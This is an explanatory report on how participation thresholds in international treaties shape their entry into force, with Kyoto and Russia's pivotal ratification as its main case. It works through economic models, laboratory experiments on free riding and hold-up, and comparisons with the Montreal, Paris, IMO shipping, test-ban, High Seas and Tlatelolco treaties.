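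The number of registered projects doubled every quarter once the Protocol was in force, reaching 26 by October 2005, with about 300 more awaiting validation (UNFCCC, *First emission credits issued under the Kyoto Protocol*, 2005). The board registered another 225 between the end of November 2005 and July 2006 (UNFCCC, *Annual report of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism*, 2006).

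The timing suggests that many investors had been waiting to see whether the treaty would take effect, since credits towards a target that never became binding might have been worthless. But the European Union also opened its own carbon market to these credits in 2005, which would probably have attracted projects even if Russia had still been undecided, and the figures don't show how much of the increase came from each change.

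### The European Union's trading scheme

The European Union acted before the Protocol was binding. Its *Directive 2003/87/EC*, adopted on 13 October 2003, set up a market in emission allowances for power stations and heavy industry. The preamble describes what the Protocol will require "once it enters into force", which then depended on ratification by Russia, whose government had just declined to give a date.

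The scheme's first phase ran from 2005 to 2007, before any Kyoto target applied, and its second matched Kyoto's period of 2008 to 2012. Even in the first phase, each member state had to keep its total allowances on a path towards its Kyoto target, according to a European Parliament summary, *Scheme for greenhouse gas emission allowance trading within the Community* (2003). Governments eased industry into the scheme by giving away at least 95 per cent of the allowances.

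A second law, the European Union's *Directive 2004/101/EC*, let governments accept Clean Development Mechanism credits in the market from 2005. The EU adopted it on 27 October 2004, three weeks before Russia deposited its ratification.

Both directives were binding as European law, whatever happened to the Protocol. This suggests that a group of willing states can go ahead while a treaty is not yet in force, if they have a way of binding one another. But few other groups have a legislature and courts like the EU's, and the scheme did not limit emissions in Japan, Canada or Russia.

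### What had to wait

No country had a binding Kyoto target before 16 February 2005. The delay had little immediate effect, because the targets began only in 2008. But the Protocol also set two deadlines for 2005. Developed countries were supposed to have made "demonstrable progress" towards their targets by then, and the parties had to begin considering what would follow after 2012.

The second of these deadlines mattered more. Without a meeting of the parties, governments discussed the years after 2012 at the convention's conference in December 2004. After long negotiations they agreed only to hold a seminar, and its terms of reference did not mention new commitments or the period after 2012. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 November* (2005) records that the parties set up a formal process in Montreal a year later. Investors were already asking for such a process because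 nobody knew whether credits would have any value after 2012. If the Protocol had entered into force earlier, the process could have started earlier, though governments that found the subject so difficult in 2004 might well have put it off until the deadline anyway.

The compliance procedure also had to wait. Governments negotiated its text at Marrakesh but left the parties to decide whether to adopt it as an ordinary decision or as an amendment to the Protocol, which countries would have had to ratify separately. The parties adopted it as a decision in Montreal, and the new Compliance Committee first met in Bonn in March 2006, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the Meeting* (2006). The delay did little harm because no country could miss its target until the end of 2012.

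### Was the wait wasted?

The targets covered a fixed period, 2008 to 2012, so each month of delay in the Protocol's entry into force left one month less between the day the targets became binding and the day they began to apply.

The threshold caused only part of this delay. Until Marrakesh, governments did not know how forests would count or how trading would work, and many would have hesitated to ratify under any entry-into-force rule. From 13 December 2002, however, only Russia's ratification was missing. If Russia had deposited it that day, the Protocol would have entered into force on 13 March 2003, leaving four years and nine months to prepare. The actual date left two years and ten months. Russia's delay after December 2002 shortened the preparation time by 23 months, or about two-fifths.

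The delay in entry into force mattered more for some countries than for others. Russia had surplus emission allowances and nothing to prepare. EU members lost little because they had their own law. The delay mainly hurt countries with demanding targets whose governments or companies waited to act until they knew the treaty would bind them. Power stations last for decades, and a company with less than three years' notice can do little beyond changing fuels, saving energy or buying credits. The rise in developed countries' emissions that the secretariat reported in Montreal is weak evidence of the delay's effect, because the figures include the United States, which would not have been bound in any case.

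Governments built the rulebook, the executive board and the European market before the treaty took force, which is a good argument that the seven-year wait was not entirely wasted. The argument is weaker for the last two years. The main rules and the board already existed by then, and governments could have written most of what they added, such as detailed rules for tree-planting projects, just as easily with the treaty in force. A meeting of the parties could also have adopted the rules at once.

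Negotiators could have preserved preparation time by starting the targets a set number of years after entry into force. But then each month that Russia waited would have postponed the emission cuts, and any country could have gained time by delaying its own ratification. Because the target dates were fixed regardless of delay, governments that expected the treaty to eventually take effect had a reason to start preparing before it did.

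## Why states set participation thresholds: models and experiments

If Kyoto had bound each country as soon as it ratified, nobody would have had to wait for Russia. But almost all environmental treaties contain a threshold of some kind, which economists call a minimum participation rule. They explain it by free riding, which means enjoying a benefit without contributing to it.

### Ten equal countries

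In a simple model, ten identical countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 3, and each cut is worth 1 to every country, including the one that makes it. A country that cuts pays 3 and gets back 1 from its own cut, so it ends up 2 worse off than if it had not cut, however many others do. If each country considers only its own interest, none cuts and none gains anything. If all ten cut, each receives 10 and pays 3, a net gain of 7.

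A treaty without a threshold does not solve this. Suppose all ten countries have joined. A country that leaves saves 3 and loses only the 1 it gained from its own cut, so its net gain rises from 7 to 9. Every other member has the same reason to leave, so the treaty collapses.

Now suppose the treaty binds nobody until four countries ratify. If exactly four do, each receives 4 and pays 3, for a net gain of 1, while the six outsiders each receive 4 and pay nothing. A member can no longer gain by withdrawing, because the treaty would fall below its minimum, all the cuts would end, and the member's net gain would drop from 1 to 0. A fifth country has no reason to join, since its net gain would fall from 4 to 2.

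| Minimum number of members | Net gain of each member | Net gain of each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (no one cuts) | – | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 28 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 49 |
| 10 | 7 | – | 70 |

A minimum of three would be too low, because three members would each receive 3 and pay 3. The minimum has to be large enough that each member gains more from the members' cuts than it pays.

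The rule works by making every member indispensable. With ten willing countries and a minimum of four, the slack is six, so no country is indispensable at first. Once six have decided to stay out, each of the remaining four becomes indispensable. With a minimum of ten, the slack is zero, so any country can stop the treaty from the start. That gives each country a strong reason to ratify, but it unavoidably also lets each one demand something extra for doing so, which is called hold-up.

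The threshold also makes ratifying safe. *Minimum participation requirements and the role of co-benefits in international climate policy* (Brumme and Rübbelke, 2023) describes climate policy as a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both take part. In the paper's version, two countries each gain 2B − C if both cut emissions, where B is the benefit of one country's cut and C is its cost. A country that cuts alone loses C, so it will cut only if it thinks the chance that the other will cut is more than C/(2B). A legal threshold removes this risk because a state that ratifies alone is not yet bound to cut. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) also presents participation rules as a response to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate.

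However, ratifying can be safe without being attractive. If a country expects only one or two others to ratify, its own ratification makes no difference and it may not bother. With a minimum of four, it also has a reason to wait, because outsiders do better than members. In McEvoy's experiments in *Not It*, subjects opted out sooner when free riders earned more.

### Choosing the number

The ten-country example takes the threshold as given. In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) let the countries choose it. The countries first agree on a minimum number of members, then each decides whether to sign, and finally they set their policies. In equilibrium, some countries join and others stay out, and the threshold keeps the members from leaving. This explains why a government that doesn't plan to sign may still vote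 for the threshold. In the ten-country example, an outsider gets 4 with a minimum of four and nothing without a minimum.

All ten countries would vote for a higher minimum of ten, because a country that does not yet know whether it will be a member can expect a net gain of 0.7 for each member the rule requires. That is 2.8 with a minimum of four and 7 with a minimum of ten. A lower minimum makes sense if additional members add little, or if one of the ten is likely to refuse.

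Courtois and Haeringer asked which combinations of target and threshold can hold at all. In *The Making of International Environmental Agreements* (2005), a treaty consists of a minimum cut α for each member and a required number of ratifications. There are n identical countries. Each gains aQ − Q²/2 from a total cut of Q, so additional cuts are worth less and less, and pays cq²/2 for its own cut q. (The letters a and c are constants that set the size of the benefits and costs.) Without a treaty each country would cut

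q₀ = a ÷ (n + c)

and a treaty has to ask for more than this. If it has no threshold, it cannot keep any members. If it has one, some threshold will work as long as the target is modest enough:

α ≤ q₀ × √(1 + c)

With c = 3, for example, members can promise at most twice what they would have done anyway. The threshold that produces the largest total cut leaves them barely better off than with no treaty, so they may well prefer a lower one.

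Membership in this model always equals the threshold exactly, since any country beyond it would gain by leaving. But Kyoto required parties accounting for 55 per cent of the counted emissions and eventually had 61.8 per cent. Canada ratified even though Poland's ratification four days earlier meant that Russia's would be enough to reach the threshold. Governments evidently had reasons to ratify besides being needed, such as domestic politics or their ties to the European Union, and most of Kyoto's parties had no emissions target. The model is more useful for showing what a threshold adds than for predicting who will join.

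The countries in these models are also identical when they choose the rule, whereas real governments know roughly where they will stand. Kesternich (2016), in *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements*, surveyed delegates to the climate negotiations and found that their preferences followed their bargaining positions. Delegates from small countries with little power tended to want a large minimum membership, while those from industrialised countries favoured a small club of the largest emitters. Delegates from countries in transition wanted a low emissions threshold, which would let the treaty enter into force without them. We would expect free riders to prefer this, but it also means giving up a veto. A government that expected to be paid for its ratification would want a high threshold.

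### When nobody knows who will refuse

If ten countries are all sure to gain from a treaty, requiring all ten to ratify is best. It is a poor choice if one of them might find the treaty too expensive, because a single refusal would deprive the others of all the treaty's benefits. Kohnz (2006) studied this problem in *Ratification quotas in international agreements*. In the paper, countries agree on a quota before they know their own costs. Each country then learns whether its own cost is high or low, but not the others' costs, and decides whether to ratify.

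If high-cost countries could still gain from full participation, a quota of 100 per cent is generally best, because every country then has to choose between a treaty with everyone in it and no treaty. If their costs are so high that they will never ratify, the quota should be as low as possible while still giving low-cost countries a reason to join.

In the ten-country example, suppose each country has an 80 per cent chance of a cost of 3 and a 20 per cent chance of a cost of 12, which is more than it would gain from all ten countries' cuts. A low-cost country has to weigh two possibilities. If enough others ratify without it, joining leaves it worse off by 2. If the treaty is exactly one country short, joining brings the treaty into force and leaves the country better off by the quota minus 3.

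| Quota | Expected loss from joining when not needed | Expected gain from joining when needed | Does a low-cost country ratify? | Chance of entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.48 | 0.70 | No | – |
| 8 | 0.87 | 1.51 | Yes | 68% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.94 | Yes | 11% |

The figures assume that all the other low-cost countries ratify. At a quota of seven, each low-cost country is too likely to be unneeded, so they cannot all be counted on to join. At ten, they all join, but the treaty almost always fails because at least one country has high costs. Eight is the best quota because the treaty can take effect with up to two countries out, and each low-cost country is still likely enough to be needed that it joins.

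Kohnz first assumes that countries decide at the same time, but in practice they can see who has already ratified. If some countries will never join, the expected total gain is lower when countries decide in sequence than when they all decide at once. Early movers may hold back in the hope that later ones will fill the quota, and once it is filled, the rest have no reason to join.

### Unequal countries

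Counting countries makes sense if they are all alike, but Weikard, Wangler and Freytag model countries that differ. According to *Supporting Environmental Agreements under Asymmetry and Minimum Participation Rule* (Li, Fujita and Zhang, 2024), members in that model can compensate one another, and the threshold is the sum of the cuts that the members would have made without a treaty. It therefore depends on the members' combined weight rather than their number, like Kyoto's second condition.

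As Russia's case showed, such a condition can make one large country indispensable where a plain count of countries would not.

In Li and colleagues' model, some rich countries, called supporters, stay outside the treaty and pay all the others to join. The rich countries first vote on how many supporters there must be before any of them pays. In equilibrium exactly that many pay, and every other country joins. In simulations, the more the two groups differed in how much they valued emission cuts, the fewer supporters the scheme needed and the larger the agreement became. Differences in the cost of cutting emissions hardly changed the agreement's size.

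In this model, supporters pay each member exactly what it would gain by leaving. This is a strong assumption, because it means a poor country cannot bargain for more based on what its membership is worth to the countries paying it.

### What an indispensable state can ask for

Suppose the tenth country in the ten-country example has no cuts to make, because its target is higher than the emissions it expects. The treaty enters into force only if all ten join. If they do, the other nine each gain 9 from the cuts and lose 3 by making their own, for a net gain of 6 each, or 54 together. The tenth gains 9 and loses nothing. If it refuses to join, all ten get nothing.

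Ratifying costs the tenth country nothing, so anything it obtains in return is hold-up. The nine would be better off paying it any amount up to 54 than losing the treaty. A standard assumption in bargaining theory is that the two sides divide the total gain equally. The total here is 63, so each side should end up with 31.5. The tenth country already gains 9 from the treaty, and the nine therefore pay it another 22.5, or 2.5 each. As a formula:

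payment = (gain of the others − gain of the indispensable state) ÷ 2

A state that did not care about the treaty at all could get 27, half of what the others gain, while one that cared as much as the other nine combined would get nothing. A government in this position therefore benefits from seeming indifferent, as Russia's government did for much of 2003.

The equal split assumes that delay hurts both sides equally. The nine will pay more if they are in more of a hurry than the tenth, and less if they have an alternative. For example, if they could make a separate agreement among themselves worth 40 to them, they would pay at most 14, because the full treaty is worth 54 to them. If the rule had required only nine countries, the tenth could not have asked for anything.

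Several indispensable states can together take more of the gain than one could alone. Suppose two of the ten countries have no cuts to make and no interest in the treaty, while the other eight gain 5 each, or 40 in total. If the two holdouts bargain separately and all three sides get equal shares, each holdout takes about 13.3, leaving the eight with a third of the 40. With k such states, the holdouts take k/(k + 1) of the gain. The split may not be equal in practice, but each additional veto still makes the treaty less attractive to the countries that have to make the cuts.

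In these examples everyone knows what everyone else stands to gain, so the two sides can agree at once. When that information is private, an indispensable state has a reason to refuse at first. *Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2024) models one player making an offer to two others without knowing how badly off they would be if the talks failed. If both have to accept, each has an incentive to vote against the first offer, since a refusal suggests that it needs a better one. If one acceptance is enough, that incentive disappears, because the proposer can leave out a player who seems to need a better offer. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) models players who announce beforehand the smallest share they will accept and sometimes cannot back down. It shows how a unanimity rule can then lead to delay that is wasteful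 for the group.

Both models concern the division of a fixed sum. They apply to treaties only where a threshold has made some state irreplaceable. That state is then in the same position as under unanimity.

### Letting groups set their own threshold

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested how people choose and use thresholds. Twelve groups of six subjects each stayed together for 20 rounds. A subject who joined an agreement paid 10 if it formed, and each member's payment gave everyone in the group 4.5. If no agreement formed, everyone kept 10.

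Each round began with a vote on the minimum number of members, from one to six. Subjects had a minute to choose, during which they could see the others' current choices and change their own. The most popular number became the minimum. Subjects then had another minute to decide whether to join, and could not change that decision. A screen showed how many of the others had joined, refused or not yet decided, so each subject could tell when the agreement depended on them.

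In half of the groups, every payment produced a benefit, so it was best for all six members to join. In the other half, only the first three payments did, so the group earned the most if three members joined and three free-rode.

| | Best if all six join | Best if three join |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in the best agreement | 27 each | 13.5 for members, 23.5 for free riders |
| Votes for the best minimum | 61% | 43% |
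| Rounds in which any agreement formed | 102 of 120 | 57 of 120 |
| Rounds in which the best agreement formed | 82 of 120 | 28 of 120 |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

The contrast is larger than it appears in the last row, because even with no agreements subjects would have earned 37 per cent of the maximum in the first set of groups and 54 per cent in the second. Relative to those baselines, the first set achieved about four-fifths of the possible gain and the second about a third.

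When a group had voted for the best minimum of six, everyone joined in 82 of 86 rounds. The agreement formed in only 28 of 59 rounds when the group had voted for the best minimum of three. In 18 of the 31 failures, the person who blocked the agreement had voted for a minimum of three.

Someone who cared only about money would not do this, because joining as the third member raised a subject's earnings from 10 to 13.5. McEvoy and colleagues explain it by dislike of inequality. Each member of a three-person agreement ends up 10 behind each of the three free riders. In the model they use, a person subtracts from their own earnings a multiple, α, of the average amount by which they trail the other five players, which is 6 here. Joining is then worth

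3.5 − 6α

and a person with an α above about 0.58 would rather see the agreement fail. Such a person might still vote for a minimum of three, hoping that three others will do the paying.

The same dislike would explain why all six members joined in 22 rounds where three would have been enough. Half the payments were wasted, and each subject gained only 3.5, but nobody got a free ride. The American senators who would not accept a climate treaty without commitments from developing countries made a similar complaint, though they were also concerned about the costs to American industry.

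McEvoy and colleagues also made some groups unequal, giving three subjects 5 for each payment and the other three 4. Agreements formed slightly less often in the unequal groups than in the equal ones. When all six subjects were needed, they formed in 82 per cent of rounds, compared with 88 per cent in equal groups. When three were needed, the rates were 45 and 50 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that inequality does not matter, because each version of the game had only three groups and the gap between the two types of player was small.

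### Unanimity or three out of four?

Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, imposed the threshold instead of letting subjects vote on it. In their experiment, 196 students played ten rounds in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed to a common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Members of an agreement had to contribute all their tokens, while outsiders could contribute as many as they liked.

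Some groups needed all four members for an agreement, and some needed three. Others first tried for four and, if that failed, could try again with a minimum of three.

| Rule | Four members (% of rounds) | Three members (% of rounds) | Any agreement (% of rounds) | Average payment per player (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 57 | – | 57 | 13.6 |
| At least three | 9 | 35 | 44 | 9.3 |
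| Four, then three | 35 | 18 | 53 | 12.4 |

Players were less willing to join under the three-out-of-four rule. This cancelled out the advantage of needing only three players, so the lower threshold did not produce more agreements. The differences in the number of agreements were not statistically significant, but payments were clearly lower under that rule than under the other two. Students were also less likely to join after a round in which three had paid and one had not.

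The two-step rule is perhaps the most relevant to treaty drafters, who might be tempted to promise a lower threshold in case the first is not met. Subjects were less willing to join at the first attempt when they knew there would be a second. Still, total payments were not significantly lower than under strict unanimity.

The two experiments produced similar results, but the research teams interpret them differently. Agreements formed in 47.5 per cent of rounds in one experiment and 44 per cent in the other, and in both games a player would need an α of roughly 0.6 to refuse a partial agreement because of inequality. McEvoy and colleagues see the frequent failures as a sign that many people dislike inequality, while Gerber and colleagues take the frequent successes as evidence that not many do. Most likely, some people object strongly to free riders and others do not, and a small group often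 contains enough objectors to block a partial agreement.

The two experiments differ more on unanimity. Across both versions of McEvoy's game, all six players joined in 89 per cent of the rounds in which their group had chosen a minimum of six. In Gerber's experiment, all four players joined in only 57 per cent of rounds. Gerber's students decided simultaneously and under a rule they had not chosen. McEvoy's subjects could see others joining, and the groups that voted for six were presumably the most willing to cooperate. Ratification is also public, which favours thresholds for treaties, but governments can watch each other for years, whereas McEvoy's subjects had a minute.

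### From students to states

Gerber and colleagues say that their conditions were very special, with identical players, small groups and perfect enforcement, but they expect the basic findings to hold in more complex settings. That is plausible for the finding that a lower threshold makes people less willing to join, but much less plausible for the success of unanimity. If four people decide independently and all join 57 per cent of the time, each joins about 87 per cent of the time. At that rate, ten people would all join in only about a quarter of rounds, and a treaty that needed all 50 of its members to join would almost never start.

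Contributions also depend on how well an agreement is enforced. McEvoy (2008) reports an experiment in which members could break their promises and had to pay for enforcement. They contributed less to the common good than when compliance was automatic, although contributions rose significantly when everyone had to join. Most treaties cannot collect contributions automatically, as the experimental software did.

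Subjects also decided only for themselves and with small sums, about 13 euros each in Gerber's sessions. A government decides for people who will bear very different shares of the cost, and it may need the approval of a parliament that the other negotiators have never dealt with. A state probably has nothing like a person's dislike of inequality, though its voters may.

The largest gap in the experiments is that they did not test hold-up. Neither McEvoy's subjects nor Gerber's could pay one another or renegotiate the terms, so an indispensable player had nothing to gain by asking for more. Each round also had a fixed end, and McEvoy's subjects counted as refusing if they did not decide within a minute. Kyoto had no deadline for ratifying, so Russia could delay its decision for years. A laboratory test of hold-up would have to give players unequal weights, let them make side payments, and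 allow an indispensable player to wait while the others' losses mounted.

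## Entry-into-force rules in other treaties

Most other entry-into-force rules have not given any state the deciding role Russia had under Kyoto. Some weight the ratifying states, some only count them, and the nuclear test ban treaty lists the states that must ratify. A 1967 Latin American treaty let each government decide how many others to wait for before being bound.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 16 set 1 January 1989 as the earliest date for entry into force. To take effect on that date, the Protocol needed at least eleven ratifications, from states and regional organisations that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals in 1986. Governments met both conditions in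 time, and the Protocol entered into force fifteen and a half months after its adoption.

A two-thirds threshold allows countries with only 33 per cent of the total to stay out, compared with 45 per cent under Kyoto. The United States consumed roughly 30 per cent of the chemicals, so it could almost have blocked the treaty alone, and if it had refused to ratify, several other countries could each have blocked it. But the United States wanted the treaty, because the US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that the skin cancers avoided were worth far more than the controls would cost, and American manufacturers expected to sell the substitutes. It was among the first to ratify, in April 1988.

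The treaty required developed countries to freeze their consumption of CFCs and then halve it within about ten years. Unlike Kyoto, it also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them, so a producer outside the treaty would lose customers as others joined.

### Why the Paris Agreement took less than a year

Governments reused Kyoto's two numbers in the Paris Agreement, which they adopted on 12 December 2015. According to Brumme and Rübbelke, the agreement would enter into force 30 days after 55 countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of *global* greenhouse gas emissions had joined. It did so on 4 November 2016.

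The Paris Agreement's threshold counted the whole world's emissions, which roughly halved the American share compared with Kyoto. In the agreement's official table, China had 20.1 per cent of emissions, the United States 17.9 and Russia 7.5.

| States refusing to ratify | Slack under the Paris rule (points) | Indispensable states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | None |
| United States | 27.1 | None |
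| United States and China | 7.0 | Russia |

An American refusal was enough to give Russia a veto under Kyoto's rule, but under the Paris rule Russia would have had one only if China had refused as well. Russia therefore had no veto to bargain with, and it did not join the Paris Agreement until October 2019, almost three years after the agreement took effect.

The obligations are also weaker. Each government sets its own target, and must report on it and submit a new one every five years, but does not break the agreement by missing it. This let President Barack Obama join on his own authority, without the two-thirds Senate vote that Kyoto would have needed. In the last hours of the conference, American negotiators had "shall" changed to "should" in a sentence about developed countries' targets, because a binding target might have required the Senate's consent.

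The United States and China formally joined the Paris Agreement together on 3 September 2016, contributing 38 of the required 55 percentage points of global emissions. Each had worried about acting without the other, and their joint step meant other governments could expect the agreement to take effect soon. Thirty-one more countries joined on 21 September. The European Union's members had all ratified Kyoto together, but this time the EU let those that were ready go ahead, and their ratifications helped to meet the threshold on 5 October.

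Governments had a reason to bring the Paris Agreement into force before the American election on 8 November, because Donald Trump had promised to pull out. A state can take back its ratification fairly easily before a treaty is in force, but afterwards it has to follow the treaty's own rules for leaving. Under the Paris Agreement, a country must wait three years before giving notice and another year before leaving. The agreement entered into force four days before the vote, which kept the United States in it until 4 November 2020. The United States rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

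These causes are hard to separate. The wider base made an American refusal less dangerous, but the United States joined because the obligations were soft. Given the dates on which other countries ratified, they would have passed 55 per cent before the end of 2016 even without the United States. That calculation probably makes the rule look better than it was, because some of those countries, especially China, might have waited if the United States had stayed out.

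### Treaties weighted by shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, often weights states by the tonnage of the merchant ships registered under their flags, so Panama and Liberia count for more than most large economies.

The IMO's ballast water convention, adopted in February 2004, requires ships to treat the water they carry for stability so that they do not release foreign species. To enter into force, it needed 30 states that together held 35 per cent of world tonnage. According to IMO (2016), Finland's accession on 8 September 2016 brought the total to 35.1441 per cent, with 52 parties. The convention entered into force a year later, thirteen and a half years after adoption.

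Equipment is a more likely cause of this delay than hold-up by a single state. Most ships would have to install a treatment system, and governments and shipowners doubted that enough approved systems were available. One flag state could not have blocked entry into force by itself, because the threshold of 35 per cent left 65 points of slack and no state's share of tonnage comes near that. Panama, which has the largest registry, joined the month after Finland, when the treaty no longer needed its tonnage.

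In the final stretch, the weights kept changing because owners often move ships between registries, a problem that Kyoto's fixed table had avoided. After Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana ratified in November 2015, nobody knew whether the states had reached the threshold. Offshore Energy's *Entry into Force of BWM Convention Yet to Be Confirmed* reports that some of the tonnage figures were unverified, and that some parties had gained ships since June while others had lost them. In January the IMO could say only that the 47 parties held at most 34.56 per cent. The verified figure was 34.35 per cent, according to ECO Magazine's *IMO*, and the parties did not make up the remaining 0.65 points until September.

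The Hong Kong Convention of May 2009, on the safe recycling of old ships, has a more elaborate rule. IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force* (2023) lists three conditions:

1. at least 15 states;
2. at least 40 per cent of world tonnage;
3. recycling capacity of at least 3 per cent of the ratifying states' own combined fleets.

The third condition kept flag states from bringing the treaty into force without the countries that break up the ships. But the capacity required rose each time a state with a large fleet joined. The IMO's figures imply that the 22 states in the convention by June 2023 had fleets of about 720 million gross tons, so they needed 21.6 million tons of annual recycling capacity. They had 23.8 million. Liberia's accession raised the members' share of world tonnage from below 40 per cent to 45.8, so Liberia must have supplied at least 5.8 percentage points, which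 alone raised the recycling requirement by at least 2.7 million tons. Bangladesh, one of the largest recyclers, joined on the same day.

Bangladesh's position resembled Russia's in some ways. It handled 43.2 per cent of the tonnage sold for recycling in 2024, according to a United Nations review cited in Ahmed's *HKC and Basel*. Norway had paid about 4 million dollars since 2015 for an IMO project on safer recycling there, which trained workers and prepared the legal steps for joining. The IMO credits the project with helping to bring about the accession. The sum is small compared with the cost of improving dozens of yards, so it looks more like help with the cost of joining than a payment won through hold-up.

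The Hong Kong Convention entered into force on 26 June 2025, sixteen years after its adoption. IMO's *Hong Kong Convention entry into force* lists 24 parties with 57.15 per cent of world tonnage. The convention's relationship with the older Basel Convention on hazardous waste was still unsettled in November 2026. Ahmed notes that a shipowner who complies with one does not automatically comply with the other.

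A convention on compensation for accidents with hazardous cargo has taken longer still. Governments adopted it in 1996, but it stalled over how to report cargo and collect levies from the companies receiving it, especially for liquefied natural gas, according to The Malta Independent's *Malta and the HNS Convention* (2026). To enter into force, the version amended in 2010 needed 12 states to join, including four with fleets of at least 2 million gross tons each, and 40 million tonnes of cargo liable for the levy.

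The HNS Convention weighted its threshold by contributing cargo, the quantity on which companies would be charged, so the states that mattered most were those whose companies would pay most. HNS Convention's *IMO publishes Circular confirming 2024 HNS contributing cargo reports* (2025) shows that the first eight parties had only 22.2 million tonnes between them. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden added almost 28 million when they ratified in April 2026, according to IMO's *Ratifications to 2010 HNS Convention* (2026). They presumably acted together partly because their ports compete for cargo. The conditions for entry into force were met on 29 May 2026, and IMO (2026) expects the convention to enter into force on 29 November 2027, more than 31 years after the original text.

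### The test ban and its 44 named states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted on 10 September 1996, forbids all nuclear explosions. It enters into force 180 days after all 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time.

Under such a rule, the treaty cannot enter into force unless every listed state ratifies it. If each of the 44 states had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be only 41 per cent.

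The real odds were much worse. Britain, Russia and China had wanted a rule that would bring in India, Pakistan and Israel, which were outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India objected to being named, which it saw as pressure on a sovereign decision, and never signed. The CTBT Article XIV Conference's *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025) lists nine states whose ratifications are still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in place, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

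The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, opponents mainly argued that the ban would hamper the modernisation of American weapons and that other countries would cheat undetected.

Russia ratified on 30 June 2000 and withdrew its ratification on 3 November 2023, which reduced the number of ratifications by listed states from 36 to 35. It could do this in one step because the treaty was not in force. Had the treaty been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The Russian authorities blame the United States for the deadlock, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026).

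When a treaty needs only one more state to enter into force, that state can demand concessions in return for ratifying. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still needs nine, so none of them can offer entry into force in a bargain. A concession to Egypt, for example, would achieve nothing while North Korea stays out. The missing states have mostly waited for each other. India and Pakistan watch each other, and China has little reason to ratify before the United States does.

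Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the CTBT on 7 July 2026, according to the CTBTO, the treaty's own organisation, in *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026). This did not bring the treaty closer to entry into force, because Tonga is not on the list of states that must ratify first. The CTBTO already runs 307 of its planned 337 monitoring facilities, which provide data on a provisional basis.

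However, it cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty is in force. This limit became important in 2026, when the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small test at Lop Nur in June 2020. *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), a speech by the head of a group that supports the ban, calls the monitoring data on the event inconclusive. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia and China both deny testing. Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume tests "on an equal basis", but it had not done so by late September 2026.

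North Korea is the only state confirmed to have set off a nuclear explosion this century. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty may partly explain this, although several nuclear powers had stopped testing before governments adopted it.

If the test ban had required ratification by any 60 states, it would have entered into force more than two decades ago. It would have bound Britain, France and Russia and opened their territory to inspection, while leaving the United States, China and India free to test. Whether that would have been better depends on whether Britain, France and Russia would have stayed in without the other three. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, which is a reason to doubt that all of them would have stayed.

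### Counting states

The High Seas agreement, adopted on 19 June 2023, allows countries to create protected areas in waters that belong to no state. To enter into force, it needed ratification by any 60 countries. According to the *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*, kept by a coalition of campaign groups called the High Seas Alliance, the sixtieth ratification came on 19 September 2025 and the agreement entered into force 120 days later, on 17 January 2026. This was two years and seven months after its adoption.

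Like Kyoto's count condition, this rule does not require any particular country to join. A ratification from a landlocked country counts as much as one from a country with a large deep-sea fishing fleet, even though only the country with the fleet would have to change much.

Treaties that require only a set number of ratifications can also take years to enter into force. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea also needed 60 ratifications and, by Rydberg's dates, took almost twelve years from its adoption in December 1982. Industrialised countries objected to its rules on mining the deep seabed, so nearly all of the first sixty to ratify were developing countries. Kyoto's own second round of targets, for 2013 to 2020, needed 144 ratifications, three-quarters of the Protocol's parties. Governments agreed it in December 2012, but Brumme and Rübbelke note that it entered into force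 on 31 December 2020, hours before the period ended.

### A condition that states can waive

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, opened for signature on 14 February 1967. Its negotiators disagreed about whether the ban should take effect for some states before it applied to all. The text therefore set demanding conditions for entry into force. Every state in the region had to ratify the treaty and accept international inspection of its nuclear activities. Outside powers with territories in the region had to join one protocol, and all the nuclear-armed states had to join another, promising to respect the ban.

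But any state could waive some or all of these conditions for itself when it ratified. The treaty then took effect immediately between that state and any others that had done the same. Mexico waived the conditions and El Salvador followed on 22 April 1968, so the treaty was in force between the two after fourteen months. By April 1969 eleven states had waived the conditions, enough to set up the treaty's organisation.

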